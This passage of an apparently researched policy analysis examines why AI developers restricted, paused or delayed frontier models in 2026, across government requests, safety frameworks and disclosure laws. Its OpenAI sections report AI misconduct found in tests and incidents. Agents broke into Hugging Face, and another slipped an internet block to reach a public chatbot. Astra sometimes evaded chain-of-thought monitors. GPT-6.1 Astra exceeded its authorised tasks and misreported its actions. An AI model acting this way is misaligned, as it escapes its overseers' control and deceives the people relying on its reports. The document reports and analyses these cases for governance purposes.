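Two days after the directive, a group of security specialists led by Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, published a letter asking the government to withdraw it. They accepted that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but denied that the models were "uniquely good" at it. They argued that the jailbreak only let people do ordinary defensive work, reviewing code for security problems, and that other models could do the same, including a Chinese one that anyone could download. SC Media counted 126 signatures, including those of at least 26 current or former heads of security.

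Stamos later told reporters that almost nobody in his field believed the action had a factual basis. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. In Anthropic's own tests, every model it tried could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much weaker model.

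The experts had interests of their own, since many of them use such models at work and Stamos is an executive at an AI security company. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the directive, complained that some signatories were now playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Still, anyone with the Amazon report can easily check the technical claim by trying the same prompts on another model. Outsiders don't know whether officials had further, secret evidence.

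The experts' letter supported Anthropic, but if it was right that Mythos-class models were not uniquely good at hacking in June, the company had less reason to keep Mythos 5 from the public than it had for Mythos Preview in April. Rivals may have caught up by then, or the April warning may have been too strong. Anthropic did not accept the experts' premise, and at the end of June it still described Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

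### OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 Sol

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, had asked OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 to offer the model only to partners the government approved. According to Axios, this was the first time an American AI company had received such a request before a launch.

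Altman had told his staff the day before that the launch would be limited and that he thought agreeing was the quickest way to a wide release, The Information reported. He added in a memo that the government would approve access "customer by customer". OpenAI opened the preview on 26 June without naming the customers.

In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI attributed the limited preview to the government's request and objected to making such arrangements the long-term norm for releases. It argued that they keep the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders. It accepted the delay as a short-term step while officials worked out a repeatable process.

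The post also gives a reason of OpenAI's own for limiting the release, and a reader who saw only that passage would think the preview was OpenAI's decision. The company judged that Sol did not reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI nevertheless wrote that it was pairing Sol with stronger safeguards and a phased release because of the size of the improvement and the uncertainty left by benchmarks, which could not capture every way people might use the model.

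The restriction ended in a dispute over whether OpenAI had needed the government's permission to release the model. OpenAI said the government had given it a green light. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a White House official who objected that no approval had been given because none was required. The executive order did not require approval, but Tom's Hardware cites a source who said Washington had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without it. OpenAI had reason to take that advice seriously because the government had just forced Anthropic's models off the market.

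OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Altman said that day that OpenAI had made many changes during a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials, according to Fortune (2026). But OpenAI's release announcement, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), describes the preview as a period for partners to test the safeguards and does not mention the government's request. Anyone listing restricted releases from launch announcements alone would record this one as voluntary.

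### How to tell a chosen restriction from a requested one

The table compares the two June cases with Anthropic's decision in April.

| | Mythos Preview, April | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who announced the restriction | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, after press reports |
| Main reason given | The model's hacking skills | A government order | A government request, with some doubts of OpenAI's own |
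| The company's own threshold | Its policy did not require the restriction | Anthropic considered its safeguards sufficient | Below "Critical" for hacking |
| Did the company object? | No, the decision was its own | Yes, to the evidence and the process | Yes, to the process as a lasting arrangement |
| What happened when the government relented | Does not apply | Fable 5 returned to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted users | Public release |

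An observer learns very little from who made the announcement, because the companies made it in all three cases. The stated reason is more useful, but it can be mixed, as OpenAI's was, or later accounts can omit it.

A threshold helps explain a restriction mainly when the model has crossed it, because the developer's own rules then account for the decision, with no need to look for outside pressure. If the model is below the threshold, the restriction had another cause, which could be an official's request or the developer's own judgement. Anthropic's April decision also went beyond its written policy, so thresholds alone would not distinguish it from the restriction on Sol.

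A company that objects to a restriction probably did not want it, but a company that stays silent may not have wanted it either. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares, and Bove points out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered Anthropic's plans. To stay on good terms with officials, another company in that position might describe a government order as its own idea.

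A company's actions once it is free to choose are probably the best evidence of its own policy. Both companies reopened public access almost at once, but Anthropic continued to limit Mythos 5 to vetted users. This suggests that this part of the restriction was Anthropic's own policy, although it was still coordinating with the government over which partners to add.

OpenAI's choice in July also suggests that capability alone does not explain these decisions. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in developing an attack, OpenAI reported 73.5 percent for Sol with reduced safeguards and 74.2 percent for Mythos Preview. By that one measure, OpenAI released to everyone, behind filters, a model about as skilled as the one Anthropic had withheld three months earlier. But Anthropic had by then put a filtered Mythos-class model on public sale, so the two companies were closer in July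 than a comparison with April implies. Such a convergence would be expected if competition drove these decisions, but also if both companies were simply waiting for better safeguards.

These cases also make later restrictions harder to interpret. After the restrictions on its models were lifted, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to any model that materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Officials can now raise concerns before the public knows a model exists, and a developer that agrees with them may announce the resulting delay as its own decision.

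### What the law requires developers to publish

Government action can also affect whether a developer wants to publish its concerns. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of technology advisers, said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had built a "cyber weapon", which got everyone worried. Sacks did not want the restrictions to go far, and Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports his warning that limiting access to the best American models endangered the country's lead. A developer seeing the reaction to Amodei's announcement might decide to say less about its next model. But OpenAI issued no comparable warning about Sol and received a request anyway, so silence would offer limited protection.

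California's SB 53, a state law in force since January 2026, makes some disclosures mandatory. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a level that only the largest training runs reach. Its heavier duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they deploy a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks, its results and the role of outside evaluators. They may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe and justify what they remove.

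Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software, so the April release probably counted as a deployment, and Anthropic would have had to publish some information about the model's risks. The law requires almost no public disclosure about a model that never leaves the company. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally, but the public does not see them.

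The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The code's safety chapter is for developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework and to report on each such model to the EU's AI Office before putting it on the European market. They publish summaries of the framework and reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies outside the code must satisfy the Act by other means.

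Because of these rules, a published framework or summary of test results is weaker evidence of a candid culture than it used to be. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires a developer to tell the public that it held a model back, or why. Anthropic's explanation in April was voluntary, but the rules probably required its risk summary.

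## OpenAI pauses work on GPT-6 Astra and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, August to October 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI twice told the public that it was slowing down work on GPT-6 Astra, though no law required it to disclose this. OpenAI thought Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, might be able to break into well-defended computer systems without human help. It released Astra in September but limited the model's strongest hacking functions to testers. At the end of that month, it cancelled an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had overstepped its instructions in tests and misreported what it had done.

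Safety culture does not easily explain these decisions. OpenAI had a reputation for being less cautious than Anthropic, yet OpenAI paused work, while Anthropic said in August that it had no need to. OpenAI had also just lost several senior safety staff and put its safety teams under a research executive.

### The pause and the release of Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, a system that uses tools to carry out tasks on its own. It also promised to work with government agencies and outside safety organisations on testing. OpenAI gave the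 news to a reporter first, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so it clearly wanted the public to know.

On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a broader slowdown. For two weeks it had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for doing tasks well, on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned such run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: the finding about Astra and a July incident, not involving Astra, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

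OpenAI described the two-week pause in training in the past tense on 18 August. If the pause had ended by then, it began no later than 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) also places the pause after the Hugging Face incident. The incident therefore seems to have prompted the pause, while the test results prompted the extra restrictions on Astra.

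OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users and outside developers to follow within days, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, but OpenAI planned to extend that access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. It warned other users that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

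OpenAI restricted Astra's release by delaying its launch and limiting its hacking functions, but the pause in training held back an unfinished model, so it was not a release restriction. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over hacking. That can be true only of slowing development, because Anthropic had already kept a finished model from the public for the same reason in April.

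A pause in training can also cost more than a limit on sales, because it delays every later model that depends on the work. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no sum. It estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing capacity as the activity it monitored. The length of the delay to Astra's release is unknown because OpenAI had not announced a launch date.

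### What the framework required

A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

OpenAI had fairly strong evidence that Astra qualified. The model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, the test of attack development on which Sol had scored 73.5 percent. Astra might have seen some of the software flaws in the test during training, so OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did far better than Sol, and during the test it discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by human experts, it built an attack that took over a computer when the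 browser opened a single file.

For such a model, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this wording only requires OpenAI to write the standard down. Another passage also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm while development continues. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

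*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, pointed out that OpenAI had not written the standard when it adopted this version of the framework in April 2025. The company expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra reached that level before the update. In August OpenAI promised a revision. The April 2025 version was still the current version on 27 October, when OpenAI released another Critical model, GPT-6.1 Terra, to ChatGPT subscribers and developers, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026).

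OpenAI worked out its Critical safeguards during August and described them in blog posts. It never stopped all work on Astra. Projects that met the new controls continued, and OpenAI itself judged which ones did. It is hard to call this a breach, since OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical in August and had described its safeguards by the time it made that classification. But outsiders cannot confirm that OpenAI complied, because there was no published standard to check against. The framework required OpenAI to look for the danger and name it, but left most of the response to the company's judgement.

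OpenAI reported large improvements over Sol in its own tests.

| What OpenAI tested | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Share of forbidden hacking requests refused when testers tried to get around the safeguards | 59% | 91.5% |
| Share of simulated tests in which the model attacked surrounding systems instead of doing its task | 56% | 0% |
| Share of misaligned outcomes in a test of computer use | 18.8% | 3.4% |

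OpenAI modelled the middle test on the Hugging Face break-in and ran it without its usual safeguards against hacking. The figures for computer use come from Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. An outcome is misaligned if the model acts against its developers' or users' intentions.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had become harder to monitor Astra by reading its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI relied on those monitors to stop Astra if its training failed to make it behave. The company replied that Astra was less likely than Sol to break restrictions in the first place.

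### GPT-6.1 Astra fails its alignment tests

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, as part of ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained in the article that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and for telling users what work it had done.

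In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, or used outside tools when that was unsafe. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave false accounts of its own actions, according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that the new version was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. This persistence makes a model more useful for long jobs, but the model may also keep going when it should stop and ask.

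Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was closer to Anthropic's judgement in April than to OpenAI's announcement of 7 August. OpenAI's framework lists alignment among the possible grounds for judging a model safe enough to release, but it didn't set a score for honesty or obedience that the model had to reach. OpenAI's leaders decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The Critical threshold doesn't explain the decision, because OpenAI had already released one Critical model and would soon release another.

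The decision was also a judgement about product quality. A model that exceeds its instructions and then misdescribes its work harms the customers who pay for it, whereas a model that can break into banks mostly harms people who never bought it. Jain talked about safety and alignment, and there is no reason to doubt that the concern was real, but the same test results also gave OpenAI a commercial reason not to sell the model.

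OpenAI also gave up less than it might have. It kept GPT-6 Astra on sale and released a cheaper model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol. Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex'e Getirdi* recounts the release, which came at OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September, the day after the news broke. OpenAI's own price comparisons suggest that Sol cost about a fifth as much per token as GPT-6 Astra. Most customers therefore still had an upgrade available, and OpenAI could keep competing with its rivals.

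Unlike GPT-6 Astra, which had a limited release, GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public. Reports describe a cancellation, not a limited release in October. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI scrapped the model and released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. This was a few days before Anthropic's expected stock market debut.

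The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a related fault. OpenAI reported that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model was better at evading monitors in some tests. Mowshowitz credits the company with reporting such results plainly but doubts that it has a plan to fix the monitoring problem.

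OpenAI may have decided that a milder version of the fault was acceptable, or it may have lowered its standard after seven weeks without the upgrade. Test scores for GPT-6.1 Astra would help settle this, but the press accounts of its cancellation include none. Developers normally publish such scores in a system card when they release a model, so the least public evidence is usually available for models they cancel.

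### Safety staff leave and safety moves under research

In July OpenAI placed its safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety and reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that Johannes Heidecke, head of safety systems for two years, left after the change and that Jain took over on an interim basis. In a memo to staff, quoted in the aidatumpoint newsletter's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Chen wrote that demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training models faster and "release cycles have come down greatly".

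Others left around the same time. Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Joshua Achiam, the chief futurist, both left in July. Achiam had run the seven-person mission alignment team until OpenAI dissolved it early in the year and moved its members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. In August the Financial Times reported that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, had left after less than a year. Gizmodo traces the pattern back to May 2024, when Jan Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved his team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people.

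The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe, the question OpenAI had to answer about Astra a week later. OpenAI denied the report, and a spokesperson told TNW that the team still existed and that leaders for hacking, biology and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) treats the division of the work among existing teams as undisputed. Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to research on AI systems that improve themselves.

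It is hard to tell what these changes show about OpenAI's safety culture, though they look bad. Twelve executives left the company in 2026, including people in charge of sales and operations, according to a Business Insider count cited by TNW, so part of the apparent exodus from safety was turnover across the company. Most of the safety staff who left that summer have not publicly said they left over disagreements about safety. Leike complained to the Financial Times that OpenAI neglected safety for "shiny products", but he had left two years earlier and then joined Anthropic.

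TNW also presents a case for the new arrangement. Colleagues can send warnings to a central risk team and then forget them, while specialists who work beside the engineers may get problems fixed sooner. Much of what OpenAI paused in August was training, which researchers run. An executive in charge of both research and safety may have found it easier to stop that training than a separate safety chief would have, although that executive is also accountable if research falls behind.

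Under OpenAI's framework, its leaders make the final decision, overseen by a committee of the board. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, which the leaders can accept or reject. The reorganisation may not have changed any of this. But OpenAI has not said who argued for the August restrictions or whether anyone opposed them, so the departures are weak evidence of how those who stayed made the decision.

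### Anthropic sees no need to pause

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI disclosed its pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report. In it, the company argued that it would not have to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in the report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* calls the contrast "a bit of a script flip", since Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious company in public.

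But the two companies were in different positions. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed test environment in July. Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems during tests, but without escaping, because Anthropic had mistakenly given them internet access. Altman said OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", while Anthropic said its safeguards prevented behaviour that would call for a pause. If both were right, OpenAI paused because its models behaved worse, and an equally cautious company with better-behaved models would have carried on. If Anthropic was wrong about its models, it was not cautious enough. Outsiders could not check either claim in August.

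The companies' rules also differed. OpenAI had a written threshold for a model's hacking ability that could interrupt development, whereas Anthropic's policy had not required it even to restrict Mythos Preview. The same test result could therefore require action from OpenAI but not from Anthropic.

OpenAI's reputation may also have been a little unfair. In July 2025 the company had indefinitely delayed the release of an open-weight model to run more safety tests, according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI's Open-Source Model Over Safety*. The contrast with Anthropic did not last long. By 22 September both companies had briefly paused work on new systems, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI release cheaper AI even as safety fears grow*, an AFP report in The Straits Times.

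### Why OpenAI held back

The timing of the training pause and the changes OpenAI made during it suggest that the company was reacting to the Hugging Face incident. It isolated its test environments from the internet and extended monitoring to previously unmonitored training and evaluation runs. This response counts as reactive on Hudson's ladder. It was still more than many companies do, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called the pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling later concerns.

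On 20 September an agent in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI took about two and a half hours more to stop the run. Under the procedure OpenAI had described in August, staff who received an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary were expected to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. After stopping the run, OpenAI halted training and tool use for its most capable models, and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

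OpenAI tied the restrictions of 7 August to a test result and a level it had defined in advance, so the incident does not fully account for them. This is the clearest case in 2026 of a written threshold affecting a leading model, and it supports the safety maturity explanation. The company found the capability, compared it with its criteria, tightened its controls and published the result within a day. What happened next supports that explanation less strongly, because the framework did not specify what safeguards would be enough.

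Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, and that without a pause even more of its researchers would have left. If he is right, competition can encourage caution as well as haste, because developers also compete for researchers, some of whom will leave a company they consider reckless. The departures would also help explain the pause. But Freedman works outside OpenAI and is guessing what its staff would have done. Supporting his claim would require internal messages or accounts from the researchers.

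A planned stock market listing could favour a pause, because another break-in shortly before a share sale would be very damaging, or an early launch, because investors want growth. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) discusses the summer's departures in the context of the planned listing, and TNW also links the reorganisation to it. The listing may explain why OpenAI reorganised its safety teams, but not why it paused work. By 22 September OpenAI had postponed the listing until 2027, so an imminent share sale cannot have led it to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra the following week. It still had investors to reassure, however, as it was raising private money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

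Some critics doubt the companies' motives more generally. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher at King's College London, told Tom's Hardware that American developers who call for a slower pace have "some safety concerns" and "some commercial anxiety", because cheap Chinese models are undercutting them. That could explain calls for everyone to slow down, but it explains a pause by one company much less well. OpenAI stopped part of its training while Anthropic said it would carry on and the makers of open-weight models were, by a Mozilla estimate, only a little over four months behind. If competitive pressure were the whole explanation, OpenAI would have kept going. However, the pause was only two weeks, and OpenAI may have felt able to accept the delay because a model as strong as Astra was nearly ready.

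Government instruction is a less likely cause here than in June. Officials may have had some influence, since OpenAI said it would work with agencies on testing and both companies were dealing with a voluntary federal review whose details were not public. But no report describes an order or request, and OpenAI had openly cited the government when it limited Sol.

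## Google restricts Gemini 4 Argon and Meta delays a Muse model, September 2026

On 30 September 2026, two days after the news that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, Google announced its strongest model, Gemini 4 Argon, and said the public would have to wait for it. Vetted cybersecurity specialists got access first, and paying customers got it 13 days later. Earlier in September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in a social media post that the company had delayed "Muse" for several months to work on safety and security.

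By September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both restricted leading models, so a company might restrict a release simply because its rivals had. Imitation was a much less likely explanation for Anthropic's restriction in April, when it had no recent example to follow.

### Google's terms

Google said it wanted to keep hackers from misusing Argon. eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an AFP report, quotes Google's chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who wrote that releasing "frontier capabilities at this level" safely required a phased approach. Google would collect feedback from testers before opening the model to others. It also gave the US government early access, which it said was voluntary. Officials had intervened in two releases in June, so government influence is hard to rule out, but the AFP report doesn't mention a government request.

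The first outside users belonged to the Fairwind Program, which Google had launched on 2 September to give defenders early access to its best security tools. According to the terms in Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, Google checks the background of every organisation that applies. A member may give access only to its own security teams, must track how they use the model, and may not share or resell it. Those teams may analyse malware and simulate attacks, but only for defence or academic research.

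In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Google's vice-president for security and privacy, Flynn (2026), put the membership at more than 650 organisations. He said early access was meant to give defenders a head start on attackers, the same reason Anthropic had given for Project Glasswing. The members may not all have received Argon in September, since Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* describes the first users as a small batch.

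These users and Google's internal teams could use Argon without the usual limits on hacking tasks, according to StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon*. Google designed the ordinary version to refuse help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. InfoCom's *Η Google παρουσιάζει το νέο μοντέλο αιχμής, το Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that thousands of Google employees were already using Argon for programming and research. The restriction therefore did not interrupt Google's own research, unlike OpenAI's pause in August, which had interrupted training.

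### The level Argon reached

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, points at which a model without safeguards could help cause severe harm. Google also uses a lower alert threshold to flag when a model may be getting close to one. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* summarises Google's model card (a short version of a system card) for an earlier model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for hacking but not the critical level.

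The launch reports from AFP and Engadget give no level for Argon. CoinGape's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Advanced AI Reasoning Capabilities* says that Google assessed the model for biological misuse, cyber threats and unauthorised actions by agents, and that a model card describes the safety testing. Google DeepMind's index, *Model cards*, lists that card as updated on 13 October, the day access widened, so there may have been an earlier version.

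Argon's level would help show what sort of decision Google made. If the model was at the critical level, the restriction would resemble OpenAI's limits on Astra, which followed from a threshold OpenAI had written down in advance, and this would favour the maturity explanation. If the model was rated lower, the restriction would look more like Anthropic's judgement about Mythos Preview.

### Four models in seven weeks

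On 13 October Google opened Argon to developers, businesses and subscribers to its paid Pro and Ultra plans. Free users still had no access. According to CoinGape, Google also said it would extend Fairwind to hundreds more vetted security partners from that day.

A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, went through similar stages. Google announced it for "a subset of cyber defenders" and opened it to other users about two weeks later, as Willison noted on his blog. Google followed it with Gemini 4 Hydrogen, a cheaper model that also serves free users, and on 18 November with Gemini 4 Neon. Willison tried Neon on the day Google introduced it and mentions no period reserved for defenders, although Neon scores 61 on a general index of ability in Google's own chart and Carbon scores 60. That index does not measure hacking specifically. Holding back a similar model would have protected very little once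 Carbon was on sale.

There is no sign that these restrictions slowed Google much. It released four Gemini 4 models in seven weeks, and Argon's 13-day wait was as long as the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol that the government had requested from OpenAI. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* notes that Google gave no date for a public release in September. But Google had already published prices and named the paying customers who would get access next, so it probably expected the wait to be short.

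The wait probably didn't cost Google much revenue either. Google planned to sell Argon at half price until the end of November, charging $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Two weeks of discounted sales is a small sum for a company of Google's size, so the case is weak as a costly signal.

It also gave defenders little time. Early testers used Argon to find a flaw in software that hospitals around the world rely on, and many hospitals would need more than 13 days to install a fix. After 13 October, defenders had to depend mostly on the refusals built into the public version.

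### Why Google dropped Gemini 3.5 Pro

Argon took the place of Gemini 3.5 Pro, a flagship model that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had promised for June. Google was still testing 3.5 Pro in July and listed it as "coming soon" in early September. Shao (2026), in *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded internal versions because they improved too little on Flash, its smaller and cheaper line. Engadget, in *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*, infers that Google chose to concentrate on Gemini 4. Neither article mentions a safety reason.

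On this evidence, Google abandoned a disappointing product rather than restricting a release. Without the Journal's report, though, an outsider could not have ruled out that Google had quietly withheld a dangerous product.

Google was also under heavy competitive pressure. In early September its best model ranked tenth on one widely watched index, behind Meta's new Muse Spark 1.3, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, taunted the company online with "gemini who?" Four weeks later Google had a model that it considered comparable to OpenAI's Astra, which paying customers could already use. Google still didn't sell Argon to everybody on the first day, so competitive pressure alone did not decide the matter. But the wait was so short that Google may have expected to lose almost nothing by it.

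Google may also have waited because computing capacity was scarce. It had told investors that its supply was constrained, and a staged launch spreads demand over time. However, Google offered its best model at half price two weeks later, which it would have had little reason to do if it badly needed to limit demand.

### Zuckerberg's remark about Muse

Zuckerberg wrote in a post on 15 September that "Meta delayed shipping Muse for several months to focus on safety and security." He added that Meta had done so as part of its day-to-day work, without first calling on everyone else to do the same. The post came days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for developers to slow down and Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026), an article in Telugu, prints the English post in full.

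News reports disagree about what Zuckerberg meant by Muse. Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar al ritmo"* (2026) describes it as Meta's personal AI agent, while ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls it an advanced AI model. Meta also uses the name for several models, including Muse Spark. Zuckerberg's post gives no version, dates or test results, and does not mention Meta's safety framework. Its only link is to an essay on the future of AI that he published in August. The reports repeat his claim about the delay without adding any supporting document.

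Meta's earlier Llama models were open-weight, but Muse Spark, which succeeded Llama 4 in April, is closed, so Meta can now limit who uses it and how. If open weights were the main reason Meta had not published restrictions, it should start to do so for its closed models. The Muse delay is a poor test of this because developers can also delay open-weight models. Meta has also revised its safety framework, so it would be hard to tell whether a change in its behaviour came from the new procedures or from its control over the servers.

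### The case against slowing down

Zuckerberg argued that each developer can set a safe pace for itself. He wrote that people will not want agents that ignore their instructions, so a laboratory that neglects alignment will fall behind, and that developers face significant liability if their models cause harm. He recommended using outside evaluators, as Meta already does in several areas. He also urged other companies to follow Meta in committing most of their computing capacity to serving people instead of racing to build AI that improves itself. Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026) interprets his post as a rejection of a coordinated slowdown.

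The argument about customers is strongest for faults that customers notice, such as GPT-6.1 Astra's false accounts of its own work. It is weaker for hacking, because the victims are usually people other than the customers, and buyers may prefer a model that is skilled at it. Liability is supposed to deal with such harm, but a victim would first have to trace the attack to a particular model and then show that the developer was responsible.

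If Zuckerberg is right that safety wins customers, Meta delayed Muse partly for its own commercial benefit, and the delay is weak evidence that the company would accept a loss for safety's sake. He may well be right about the incentive, but he had an interest in making the argument because a coordinated slowdown would have constrained Meta just as its models were overtaking Google's.

### What outsiders can check

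Google announced a restriction as it began and stated its terms. Zuckerberg described a delay that was apparently over.

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse |
|---|---|---|
| When the public learned of the restriction | On the first day | Apparently after it had ended |
| What the company held back | A named model | Unclear: an agent or a model |
| Length | 13 days | "Several months" |
| Who had access meanwhile | Fairwind members, the US government and Google staff | Not stated |
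| Stated reason | Misuse by hackers | Safety and security |

Anyone who tried to use Argon on 1 October could confirm it was unavailable, and Fairwind members could say whether Google enforced its terms. Google's motive and what it did during the two weeks are harder to check. Digital Trends and Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* cover the prices and uses of the wider release but mention no fault that testers found or Google fixed. A list of changes to the safeguards between 30 September and 13 October would make the safety reason much more convincing.

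To check Zuckerberg's claim about Muse, an outsider would first need to know which product he meant and when Meta originally planned to launch it. Even then, products run late for many reasons, and a company can cite the most flattering one afterwards. The claim still has some value, because Meta's employees know whether it is true and could contradict it. External evaluators might also be able to confirm what they tested and when.

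Zuckerberg's post counts only loosely as a published decision. He gave a reason for the delay, but too late for anyone to watch how Meta carried it out, and he mentioned the delay as part of an argument about whether the industry should slow down. If Amodei had not started that argument, the public might never have heard about the delay.

### Did Google follow Anthropic and OpenAI?

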